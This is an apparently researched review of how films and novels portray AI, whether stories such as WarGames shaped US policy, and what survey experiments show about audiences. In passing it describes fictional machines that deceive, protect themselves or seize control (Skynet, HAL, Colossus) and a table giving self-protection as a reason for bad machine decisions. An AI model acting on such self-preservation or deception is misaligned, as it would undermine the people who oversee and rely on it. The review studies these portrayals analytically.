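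The survey covers non-fiction as well as fiction, and it classifies hopes without showing how much more common one is than another.

Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, studied the jobs of fictional machines. With seven experts from Japan's association of science fiction writers, they picked 115 machines, 93 of them from novels and almost half from Japan, so the sample helps offset a focus on Hollywood. The largest group was 46 human-like robots, whose most common job was housework. Another 25 machines were infrastructure, like Skynet, and mostly managed facilities. The other 26 were "buddies", such as HAL, which work alongside people and most often did military work.

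The experts were looking for variety, so when several machines were similar, they kept only the original. HAL and a hundred imitations of it would count once, so these numbers don't measure how common each portrayal is in fiction.

### Who builds the machine

The most useful count of AI makers comes from *Who Makes AI?*, in which Cave, Dihal and colleagues studied how often films show women as AI scientists. They searched 1,413 films from 1920 to 2020 that had made a lot of money or won prizes, and found AI in 142. In 86 of those, they could identify at least one maker. Nine of the 116 makers were female.

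A company made the AI in 32 of the 86 films and a military organisation made it in 10. In at least 44 films, about half, neither did. Companies made the AI about three times as often as armed forces, so films about military AI like *Colossus* and *WarGames*, which shape much discussion of the subject, are not typical even of successful films about AI.

In 10 of the 32 company films, no individual scientist was in charge of the AI, so viewers can blame only the firm and whoever runs it (a man in every film but one, which has a female emoji). This is some evidence that the problem of many hands appears in popular films, although a film may also leave out the scientist to save time.

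Cave and colleagues classed 38 of the 116 makers, about a third, as geniuses. One is Tony Stark of the *Iron Man* films, who designed a circuit board at age four. Making the character a genius makes it easier for a writer to leave out tests and inspectors, since nobody else in the story could check the work.

Choosing films by revenue and prizes favours big franchises, and the study doesn't cover novels. A more serious problem for this report is that the maker often isn't the person who decides to deploy the AI. In *Terminator 2*, Cyberdyne makes the processors, Congress pays for Skynet and the armed forces rely on it. Recording the maker as "company" would be correct but would leave out the decision to deploy.

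Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, took 113 films from IMDb and ran 565 pages of plot synopses through software that groups passages by vocabulary. One group, which includes *Colossus* and *WarGames*, has "president", "soviet", "government" and "military" among its typical words. It accounts for 8 per cent of the text the software could classify. A group typified by "gun", "shoot" and "run", much of it from the *Terminator* films, accounts for 27 per cent.

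This seems to confirm that fiction pays little attention to governments, but I would not rely on it, because the percentages are shares of text and a film with a long synopsis counts for more. Vocabulary is also a bad measure of a subject's importance to a story. *Terminator 2* covers the deployment of Skynet, which drives the plot, in a few lines and spends most of its running time on the chase.

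### What fictional machines decide

In the much larger *SciFi-Benchmark* study, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) asked a language model to list works in which an AI or robot makes an ethical or unethical decision, and to recall each such moment. The model then described the situation in general terms and generated better and worse things the machine might have done. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers from 824 works.

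The model was not given the texts and relied on what it had learned about them in training. Its output contains some errors. For example, it describes Skynet as attacking to preserve the planet, but in the film Skynet attacks to protect itself. Also, 95 of the 824 works are scientific books rather than fiction.

People are likely to quote the finding that the fictional machines' decisions matched human judgement only 21.2 per cent of the time. That figure comes from six works, not 824. Three people judged the answers to 51 questions drawn from *2001*, *R.U.R.*, *The Terminator*, *WALL-E*, Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is a work of philosophy. The main results use only the answers on which all three judges agreed. If each question contains one original decision, the figure must be 7 out of 33, because no other possible fraction rounds to 21.2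 per cent. If those 33 had been a random sample of decisions in fiction, the true share could still be anywhere from about 11 to 38 per cent. They were not a random sample, and two of the six works are about machines exterminating humanity.

Sermanet and colleagues contrast this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which agreed with the judges on 79.4 per cent of answers, and on 95.8 per cent when given a list of rules to apply. The highest-scoring list was an amended version of the Three Laws of Robotics, which Asimov invented for his stories. They conclude that the usual plot, in which a machine misreads its instructions, does not match modern AI.

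The comparison is uneven, since Gemini had to judge whether an answer was acceptable, while the fictional machines had to act in scenes that writers created because something was about to go wrong. Guessing would score about 52 per cent on Gemini's task. Recognising that a nuclear strike is a bad answer is also much easier than behaving well while running a real system for months.

The same project has a second table, which covers far more works and is more interesting. The language model labelled the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works:

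| Reason for the machine's bad decision | Share of moments |
|---|---|
| It misinterprets its directives | 14.8% |
| It makes a utilitarian calculation | 14.6% |
| Its goals conflict | 11.9% |
| It misjudges a risk | 11.3% |
| It protects itself | 5.1% |
| It lacks empathy | 0.5% |

If these labels are even roughly right, malice and coldness are less common in fiction than its reputation suggests, and badly chosen instructions are more common. But every label describes a fault in the machine. HAL's goals conflict because officials ordered it to lie, and the watchbirds misread "murder" because nobody told them which organisms count. A coder could label both cases by the machine's reasons without recording that people caused the problem. The table also doesn't show who put the machine in charge, or why.

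### How often the story ends in disaster

Two informal counts appear to disagree about this. For Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, a statistics blogger had a model read more than 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia. AI appeared in nearly 15 per cent of this decade's films and was the villain about half the time, a proportion that had hardly changed in seventy years. The film writer Boyd, in *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, found complete catastrophe in only 20 of 157 films, or 13 per cent. (His article also mentions an earlier-looking total of 61 films, with catastrophe in about one in nine.)

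Both can be right, because they counted different things. Here are five invented films, coded three ways.

| Invented film | Disaster threatened | Disaster begun | Disaster completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missile computer starts a countdown and a technician stops it | Yes | No | No |
| A program starts shutting off a country's power in winter, and engineers regain control by morning | Yes | Yes | No |
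| A defence network destroys most of the world's cities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A household robot murders its owner | No | No | No |
| A ship's computer brings its crew home | No | No | No |
| **Share of films** | **60%** | **40%** | **20%** |

Counting how many of the same films have an AI villain would instead give 80 per cent, because the household robot would now count. Leaving out the last two films because neither machine could cause a catastrophe would change the figures to 100, 67 and 33 per cent.

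Stat Significant's article counts a villain in half the films, then treats this as a 50 per cent chance that AI will seek to annihilate humanity. These are different measures, because most villains aim for something less than annihilation.

Boyd's categories are clearer but still combine unlike cases. He puts 81 films under "threat averted", which covers both missiles that never launch and a killer doll that someone destroys. Adding these to the 20 complete catastrophes gives 101 films, or 64 per cent, with a serious threat, though not necessarily to a city or a country. He also counts *Colossus* as full doom although nearly everyone survives, because his definition includes permanent rule by a machine. This is defensible, but a definition based only on deaths would put the film in a different category.

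Whether a disaster counts as completed or averted also depends on the scale used. *Fail-Safe* ends with Moscow and New York destroyed but a general nuclear war avoided, so the disaster is completed at the scale of a city but averted at the scale of humanity.

### What screen stories leave out

For *Untold AI video* and the 2018 blog posts behind it, Noessel collected manifestos in which researchers and institutes set out what people ought to do about AI. He reduced them to 49 demands and looked for each one in science fiction films and television series. He found 22. The 27 he could not find included methods for evaluating risk, liability law, and the right to have a human review a machine's decision.

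These gaps closely match two of the six questions asked of every story so far: what test or check exists, and who answers for the result. Noessel explains some of the gaps by noting that building things is slow, repetitive and dull to film. *Person of Interest*, which he rates the most scientifically sound of the works he surveyed, shows the Machine's development only in flashbacks.

His conclusions rest on one person's reading, as he acknowledges, and he matches stories to subjects loosely. He counts a story about machines subjugating people as a match for the demand that an AI's goals agree with ours, even if nobody in the story tries to make them agree. He also left out prose fiction. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* is almost entirely about a method for evaluating risk, and "Watchbird" includes lawsuits. The missing subjects may therefore be rarer on screen than in fiction as a whole,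 and a study of novels could settle that.

### How to count deployment decisions

No published study appears to have counted decisions to deploy AI, or coded who deploys the system and why. Osawa and colleagues came fairly close by recording how many people or organisations made each machine and how independent it was, but they judged that neither could sensibly be put on a scale. *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) is the recent work closest in subject, and examines how films make particular ways of governing AI seem normal. It is a critical reading of nine very popular films, too few for a count.

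A proper count would tally decisions rather than films, because one film can contain several. In the film of *Colossus*, the President activates the machine and later lets it connect to Guardian, the Soviet computer. His main motive for the second decision is curiosity about Guardian, which fits none of the six pressures. The coders would therefore need an "other" category, and if many decisions fell into it, the list of pressures would need revising.

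For each decision, coders would answer the same six questions and record the reasons characters state separately from those a viewer infers. Otherwise, whether they recorded relief from blame as a reason would depend heavily on their opinion of politicians.

Two people would have to code the same works separately. Raw agreement can mislead here. Suppose each coder finds race pressure in 20 per cent of decisions. By chance alone they would agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 90 per cent, the usual measure, Cohen's kappa, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

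(0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

Osawa and colleagues reached 0.86, but on traits such as how human a robot looks. I would expect motives to be harder.

The sample should come at random from a broad catalogue, and estimating a share to within five percentage points would take about 385 decisions. Language models could now do a first pass over complete scripts and novels, avoiding the errors of working from memory, as long as people checked a good part of the results.

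The sample should also include stories in which the makers refuse to deploy an AI, which would be the easiest to miss. The founders in *Silicon Valley* decide against a working release, but a search for films with dangerous AI might miss the episode because it is remembered mostly for its rats.

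## Records and interviews on what the stories did to policy

Counts of films show what fiction contains, but not whether anyone in government acted on it. It is fairly easy to prove that an official saw a film, but much harder to show that the film changed what he did. *WarGames* is the best-documented case, and even its records support less than people usually claim about the film's influence.

### From RAND to Camp David

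Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes were writing the screenplay for *WarGames* in 1980. A hacker friend had told them about software that dials every number in an area code and notes which ones a computer answers. They wanted their hero to find NORAD this way, but they assumed that the military kept its computers off public telephone lines. Lasker lived a few blocks from the RAND Corporation, so he called its public affairs office, which put him in touch with the engineer Willis Ware. *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) reports that Ware had helped design the software for the real NORAD computer, and that he told them some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a port open.

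*WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983. Lasker's parents had often hosted the Reagans for dinner, and he told MEL Magazine that he arranged a screening at Camp David by calling Nancy Reagan's office. The President watched the film on 4 June. The following Wednesday he met his advisers and sixteen members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks, but he put down his index cards and told them the plot. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey answered that "the problem is much worse than you think". Kaplan based his account on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library. The reporter Lou Cannon also described a meeting with members of Congress days after the screening, according to Movie Mom's *Wired's 25th Anniversary Tribute to 'Wargames'* (2008).

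Vessey could answer in a week because specialists had been working on the problem for years. His staff sent the question to Donald Latham, a senior Pentagon official and former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Latham was a friend of Ware's and knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems. He assumed those countries could learn to do the same.

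The government was making slow progress on computer security before Hollywood listened to Ware, according to the NSA's internal history, Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (1999). People who retell the story often say the government had ignored him until then. In 1967 Ware wrote a paper warning that once many people could reach a computer from unprotected places, an intruder could roam through its secret files. He also sat on the NSA's scientific advisory board and pressed the agency's director to take up the subject. In 1972 testers attacked a Defense Intelligence Agency system and took control of it from a distant terminal. In January 1981 the Pentagon opened a computer security centre at the NSA, but when Reagan asked his question, government agencies still disagreed about how far the NSA's authority should extend.

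### What the directive covered

On 17 September 1984, about fifteen months after the screening, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) warns that foreign nations already make extensive use of the technology for breaking into such systems and that terrorists and criminals could use it too. Agencies had to secure every system that handled classified information and protect other sensitive information in proportion to the risk. The Secretary of Defense took charge of carrying out the policy, and the NSA's director became "national manager", with authority to set standards and examine government systems. The work was to begin with computers connected to communications lines, like the one the boy in the film reaches by telephone.

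The directive addressed the film's intruder but not its other theme, the decision to replace the launch crews with a computer. Nothing in the published text concerns launching missiles. Censors removed at least one paragraph near the end, but it sat among clauses about definitions and older committees, which would be an odd place for nuclear policy.

That theme also had a source in General Hartinger, the commander of NORAD. If Lasker remembers correctly, Hartinger told the screenwriters that the Defense Department was always pressing him to speed things up and get humans out of the loop, the same pressure that McKittrick applies in the film. Hartinger added that there had been false alarms and that he slept well knowing he was in charge.

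When Reagan asked about "something like this," he could have meant a stranger breaking into a military computer or a computer almost starting a war. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with him, wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that Reagan worried about an accidental launch by either side. Latham was responsible for military command as well as communications, so he could have addressed accidental launch, but he addressed break-ins, the subject he knew best from the NSA. It is quite possible that Reagan was asking about accidental war and his government dealt with computer security instead.

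David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the screenwriters, told MEL Magazine that because of the film, both superpowers took systems offline and more humans were put in the loop. He cites no document, and the directive contains no such order.

### Whether the directive needed the film

Declassified papers make the film's influence harder to judge. In the summer of 1983 Kenneth deGraffenreid, who worked for the National Security Council, convened a small group to rewrite President Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after the screening. A CIA officer sent his superiors the group's draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), which the NSA had prepared. He warned in an accompanying note that including computers changed the scope of the old policy and made the NSA's role controversial.

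Notes from the CIA (1983), which continue into February 1984, record that the agency's deputy director got the group to prepare a version that left out computers and covered only communications. The NSA then wrote a new draft, which one officer said contained "all the things we were against". If the President's interest had been driving the work, the CIA would probably have found it harder to remove computers, the subject he had asked about.

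Johnson's history attributes the directive to Soviet eavesdropping, poor security at the Moscow embassy, fears about computers, hard lobbying by deGraffenreid's circle, and the exposure of the Walker spy ring. The list does not include *WarGames*. But an official historian can fit causes to a result afterwards, and one event on this list happened too late to be a cause. Walker was arrested in May 1985, eight months after Reagan signed the directive.

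Officials had other reasons to act on computer security that year. In August newspapers widely covered the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee who had dialled into dozens of systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. In October GAO, which audits for Congress, called for a comprehensive policy in *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983). In November the NSA's director, Faurer, told his managers in *Computer Security Within NSA* (1983) that "recent media focus" had spread concerns that he considered well founded. His memo names no film, although the film was one reason reporters found teenage hackers so interesting.

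Without *WarGames*, Reagan would very probably have signed a new directive on telecommunications at about the same time. The NSA wanted the directive to cover computers and had the staff to keep asking, so computers might well have been included anyway, perhaps later. The film's most plausible effect was that Reagan already cared about the issue when the papers reached him. A memo from that summer in which Latham or deGraffenreid cited the President's question would greatly strengthen the case that the film influenced the directive.

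### Congress objects to the remedy

The directive called for the government to encourage, advise and, where appropriate, assist private computer owners. Kaplan describes it in stronger terms, writing that it put the NSA in charge of securing all the country's computers, including those of businesses and private people. It did give the NSA, an intelligence agency, authority over civilian departments. While the directive was still a draft, CIA officials questioned whether a military agency should have such a role, in a *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24*.

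Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House committee on government operations, called the directive one of the most ill-advised that any president had issued. His suspicions grew in October 1986, when Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a policy on information that was sensitive but not secret. According to CAFE's *The Basement of the White House*, officials feared that the Soviets could piece together missile technology from open databases, and the new policy meant that the government might monitor who used commercial services such as Lexis and Nexis. The administration withdrew the policy in March 1987.

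Brooks and a colleague had by then introduced a bill, number 145 according to Physics Today. Congress passed a version of it that December as the *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), which gave the National Bureau of Standards the job of setting standards for federal computers outside national security. The NSA remained responsible for secret systems and could give the bureau technical advice.

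A frightening story can draw attention to a real danger and also help people who already have a remedy in mind. The film gave no guidance on who should protect civilian computers. The NSA supplied an answer, and Congress took more than three years to change it.

The film's role in criminal law is better documented. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) reports that members of Congress watched clips from it at hearings on hacking. In 1984 Congress passed the first federal law against hacking, which grew into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Legislators were also considering the Milwaukee break-ins, so nobody can say how they would have voted without the film.

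### Campaigners against autonomous weapons

Scholars of international relations often assert that popular culture affects policy but seldom observe this happening, as the political scientist Charli Carpenter complained in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). For that paper, Carpenter interviewed leading advocates of a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without human control, and took part in key events of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

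She was exploring what her field calls constitutive effects. A film may shape what people think they are deciding about, even if it doesn't cause any particular decision. A delegate who has learned from films that killer robots walk on two legs may not recognise that a missile that chooses its own target is also a killer robot.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots already evokes fiction in its name, and its coordinator, Mary Wareham, used films when they suited her. When a remake of *RoboCop* came out in February 2014, she published a piece called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". The film probably appealed to her because it gives an unusually good picture of a human in the loop who has no control. In the remake, a company barred from selling robots to American police puts an injured officer inside a machine. In combat the software takes over, while the officer believes that he is making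 the decisions.

Campaigners mostly left the films out of their legal and diplomatic arguments and wrote about "fully autonomous weapons" and the laws of war. A diplomat who hears about RoboCop may conclude that the weapon is imaginary, and an opponent can dismiss the campaign as panic inspired by films.

The campaign would probably exist even without the films, because some of its leading organisations had already fought for bans on landmines and cluster munitions. The films more plausibly affected its name and how much press it got. Interviews are a weak test of this, because campaigners who want diplomats to take them seriously have a reason to play down the influence of *The Terminator*. Observation helps, because a researcher who is present can hear the jokes as well as the official position. Carpenter later studied the public's views in a survey experiment with Kevin Young.

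### Biden and the Entity

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required companies to share safety test results for their most powerful models with the government. The Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film's opening minutes, a rogue AI called the Entity tricks a submarine's crew into sinking themselves, and governments then compete to own the AI. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with him, said that if the President had not already been worried about AI, it would have given him plenty more to worry about.

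This claim is modest, and the dates weaken it further. The White House had published principles for the use of AI in October 2022, and Biden's staff had met the heads of the main companies in May 2023, two months before the film opened. Reed also mentioned that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The order would almost certainly have appeared without the film. It mostly imposed duties on companies and civilian agencies and left military and intelligence uses to a later memorandum, so it mostly did not address the kind of race that drives the film's plot, in which governments compete to possess the Entity.

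### The case against talking about Terminators

*Terminator* references can also do harm. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Reynolds (2023) collected examples from American defence officials. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the country should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the Terminators make decisions faster, even if they make bad ones. His question combined the pressure to keep up with competitors and the pressure to decide faster, and its image comes from a series in which handing decisions to a machine destroys civilisation.

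Ian Reynolds thinks such talk encourages the belief that safety lies in developing weapons faster. It also draws attention away from the more mundane systems that armed forces already use. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, analyses data that inform decisions about whom to attack, and the company Palantir has claimed that its software informs targeting in Ukraine. Both move part of the decision to kill from people to software.

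His examples show how officials spoke, but they don't show that the stories changed what officials bought. Work may have chosen a film simply because his audience knew it. The objection is still good, although it applies better to the famous image of the red eyes than to the plot. The successful bomber trial in *Terminator 2* is just the sort of ordinary adoption that Reynolds wants people to notice, and remembering it would help an official ask better questions than remembering the red eyes would.

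In *Orga is not Mecha* (2023), the literary scholar Teresa Heffernan argues that the fear of machines taking control comes from fiction, not science. Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, wrote in 1951 that machines would probably take control one day "in the way that is mentioned" in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. But Butler meant the novel's debate about evolving machines as an example of a misused analogy. His characters spend years arguing over whether a laundry mangle is dangerous. Heffernan says that Turing missed the satire, that later technologists followed him, and that the AI industry now worries about rogue machines to avoid thinking about the damage it does to society and the climate.

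She is right that Butler was being funny, and that a company may prefer discussing a distant catastrophe to answering for a present one. But Turing based his conclusion on the argument that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and he mentioned Butler's novel only as an illustration. An idea that first appears in a satire can also turn out to be true. Whether AI systems deceive people or resist control has to be tested by experiment and cannot be settled by the history of the idea.

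Heffernan's reading of *R.U.R.* is useful here because it focuses on the factory's owners and their profits, and so on the people who deploy the machines. It doesn't require anyone to believe in Čapek's robots.

### When a story puts a known danger on a leader's desk

*WarGames* suggests a reply to both critics. Ware's warning had not interested a president in sixteen years, and the film got it discussed in the White House within a week of opening. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this the "WarGames effect". He told MEL Magazine that before 1998 people giggled at the idea of an asteroid hitting the Earth, and that scientists have advised on films about epidemics and asteroids partly to make the public take those dangers seriously.

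Reagan asked whether the film was realistic rather than treating it as evidence. The question went to Latham, who knew the subject, and Vessey's reply relied on what Latham found. If Latham had found the break-in impossible, Vessey could have told the President so.

The science fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle led a council that sent President Reagan proposals for a shield against nuclear missiles. New America reports that he used language from them in his speech of March 1983, with little or no consultation with his own experts. A White House technical adviser later said that the staff were stunned. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, also science fiction writers, were among those who thought the plan technically impossible. The government spent billions of dollars on it and got very little that could stop a missile. Niven and Pournelle were acting as advisers, not novelists,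 so this is not quite a case of a story changing policy. But Reagan did announce a vision before anyone had tested it, which is the danger Heffernan has in mind.

### The cases nobody remembers

The Reagan Library lists about 360 screenings for the Reagans at Camp David and the White House. Weinberg, who attended many of them, wrote in 2018 that *WarGames* was the only film he knew to have affected the President's thinking. In the same article, he wrote that it only reinforced what Reagan already believed. He later told MEL Magazine that it was "just not true" that films had influenced Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons.

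Reagan watched so many films that some would resemble a policy by accident. If each had a 1 per cent chance of resembling something his officials were already drafting, three or four would look influential even if none had any effect. In June 1986 he watched *Short Circuit*, in which a military robot escapes from its makers and refuses to kill. Nobody appears to have traced a directive to it, and nobody writes articles about films that led to no directive.

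Good anecdotes also change as people repeat them. MEL Magazine's history says the committee the directive called for was never formed. But Johnson describes the NSA dominating the committee's work, and Poindexter's 1986 policy carried the committee's initials.

Officials can also have the opposite bias and prefer to credit a briefing for an idea they got from a film. Private records written at the time are the best protection against both biases. In October 1983 Reagan noted in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, had left him "greatly depressed". The entry is good evidence of how he felt that day, but not of anything he did about it. The library's list does not include the film.

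Cases in which a story should have affected a decision but did not are the hardest to find. An officer who enjoyed *Colossus* in 1970 and approved an automated system soon afterward would have had no reason to record that the film had not influenced him.

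## Surveys and experiments on audiences

Experiments can show that a story had no effect on someone, which archives seldom do. In a good test, researchers would show *Colossus*, or a scenario such as *AI 2027*, to half of a large group and then ask everyone about regulating or pausing AI. No one appears to have published such an experiment in 2025 or 2026. Researchers tested other kinds of warnings about AI in those years, and older experiments used films about robots and cruel governments.

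### What warnings about AI change

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly compared ways of describing AI, but they also had 97 Americans answer questions before and after reading excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. After reading, the participants had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Judged by Bayes factors, the data fit a change about 147,000 times better than no change for the first result and 37 times better for the second.

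Other opinions changed less. There was fairly weak evidence against any change in how much responsibility people gave to users and developers when AI did harm. The result for opinions on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising after three articles about catastrophe. The finding on safety testing is also weakened because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so the second set may simply have prompted gloomier answers. The single question about society avoids this problem.

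A live event seems to have had a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Newcomers' estimates rose most, while those of self-described experts did not rise. But the audience had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group. People also often answer 50 per cent when they mean they have no idea, so some of the newcomers may have been forming an opinion for the first time.

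In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a worry related to Heffernan's, that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from AI's present harms. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, concern about those harms stayed high even after dramatic warnings.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising people in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children were the most effective. For *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the consultancy Engagious planned focus groups that would start with everyday worries and move on to catastrophe. Its researchers found that they first needed a real case of harm to make catastrophe plausible, so they used an incident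 involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Participants then began to mention *2001*, *The Terminator* and *Mission: Impossible*. The real event seems to have made the films feel relevant, although the focus group script had also mentioned science fiction and Hollywood.

The closest test of scenario fiction is *The As-If Machine* (2026), about an AI tool that writes scenarios based on the reader's own life. One experiment, on cuts to science funding, had 1,007 American participants. A third used the tool to imagine waiting fourteen months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants. Another third read a fixed story about a girl whose cancer was cured, and the rest used the tool for an unrelated subject. Across the experiments, personal scenarios made risks feel closer but changed attitudes less reliably. If that holds for AI, a reader could find *AI 2027*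 vivid and still not want a different policy.

### Reminding people of killer robots

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, has wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films (quoted by the think tank ICDS, 2018). Opponents of a ban on these weapons make a similar assumption when they accuse campaigners of using the term "killer robots" to scare the public.

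In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects opinions on autonomous weapons. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular science fiction. Half answered this before the questions on autonomous weapons, so that they had killer robots in mind, and half answered it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" in a question affected the answers. They summarised the paper on the political science site Good Authority.

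Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey, Carpenter likewise found that people supported a campaign for a ban just as much under a neutral name as under the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". Carpenter's interviews showed that campaigners kept films out of their legal arguments. These campaigners may have worried more than they needed to about the label's effect on the public.

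"No significant effect" still leaves room for a small one. Suppose that each half of the sample contains 500 people, that they answer yes or no, and that opinion is split about evenly. The 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between the halves is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.062,

or about 6 percentage points. If 50 per cent of one half opposed the weapons and 54 per cent of the other, the researchers would have to report no significant difference. Yet a real shift of 4 points among American adults would be some ten million people. To bring the margin down to 3 points, they would need more than 2,100 people in each half.

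A reminder is also a much weaker treatment than a film, and a larger sample would not fix that. Most of these people had presumably known about the Terminator for decades. If the films had made everybody more hostile to such weapons years earlier, both halves of the sample would have been equally hostile, and the comparison would have missed the effect. So the experiment is good evidence that mentioning killer robots does little to most people, but it reveals little about the effect of growing up with films about them.

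Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger when they answered the film questions first.

People who already distrust machines may enjoy films that match their views, so the association doesn't show that the films persuaded them. Heavy viewers may also differ from others in age, sex or politics, and researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured. The association also changes direction with the subject. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found that people who watched more science fiction were more favourable to AI. Both results could be right, since someone can like AI and not want it to choose whom to kill, but together they rule out the simple explanation that films frighten people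 away from the technology.

The reminder's effect on heavy viewers is better evidence of causation, because the reminder was randomly assigned. But it may only have brought to mind an opinion they already held. People who answered the film questions second had also just been thinking about killer robots, which could have affected which films they remembered seeing. The group was also small. If a tenth of the sample were heavy viewers, there would be about fifty in each half, and the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of nearly 20 points. In a group that size, only a large observed effect is statistically significant, so the published figure may well be too high.

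Asking people directly what influenced them doesn't help much. When Young and Carpenter let people explain their opinions in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. In a survey by Negi (2026) that included technical and non-technical students, 67.5 per cent said science fiction films were a primary influence on their views of AI. Negi's survey was about films, which probably explains much of the difference. People may also not know where their fears came from.

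### Showing people a story

Calvert Jones and Celia Paris did give people a story, though not one about AI. For *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) had participants read passages from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, in which young people rebel against a cruel government, and then watch 16 to 18 minutes of scenes from the films. The three experiments involved 272 adults recruited online, 408 students from 28 colleges and 293 students at one university. Afterwards, participants used a slider to show how far various actions are justified against an unjust government, from 0 for "never" to 100 for "always". The online appendix by Jones and Paris gives the average ratings for armed rebellion:

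| Experiment | Story | Comparison group | Rating in comparison group | Rating after the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *The Hunger Games* | No story | 13 | 22 |
| 1 | *Divergent* | No story | 13 | 24 |
| 2 | *The Hunger Games* | No story | 22 | 31 |
| 3 | *The Hunger Games* | No story | 24 | 29 |
| 3 | *The Hunger Games* | News of protests in Thailand | 23 | 29 |

Even after the story, the average answer was much closer to "never" than to "always". In a piece for Good Authority, Jones and Paris describe the increases as seven or eight percentage points. These are points on a slider, not the percentage of participants who changed their minds.

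The third experiment is weaker than the others. Neither of its differences on armed rebellion is significant at the 5 per cent level, even though Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests, which count only a change in the expected direction and are easier to pass. The story did raise ratings of violent protest compared with the news from Thailand. In the second experiment, another group watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which had no significant effect. This suggests that violence alone was not the cause, but this group also spent much less time with a story, watching for under six minutes and reading no passages.

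The effects were narrow. Ratings of civil disobedience hardly changed, perhaps because they were already above 70, and the stories did not reduce trust in politicians, contrary to what critics of dark fiction often fear. People seem to have absorbed the specific lesson that violence against an unjust government can be right, without becoming gloomier about politics in general. A film about a dangerous computer, such as *Terminator 2*, might similarly make viewers more willing to approve of sabotage like Dyson's without changing their views on regulation, but nobody appears to have tested this.

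In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch either the complete film *Robot and Frank*, about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and his service robot, or a science fiction comedy with no robots. Students who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what such robots could do for old people, by a full point on a five-point scale. The difference was almost as large when they answered again about two weeks later.

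The film did not make the students significantly more willing to use a robot. They scored 0.16 points higher on another five-point scale, with a margin of error of about half a point, so the film might have made them slightly less willing or a good deal more willing. Appel and colleagues stress an indirect path in which the film gave students a clearer idea, those with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted their own values better, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. But only the film was randomly assigned, so the later links are correlations, and some students may have felt that robots fitted their values because they already wanted one.

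*Robot and Frank* is also a kind film. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a story about dangerous human hubris might have had the opposite effect. The clearer idea is the part of their result most likely to carry over to *Colossus*, and it could be harmful if it is wrong. Viewers might learn to look for a computer that announces its plans in a metallic voice and overlook a silent targeting program.

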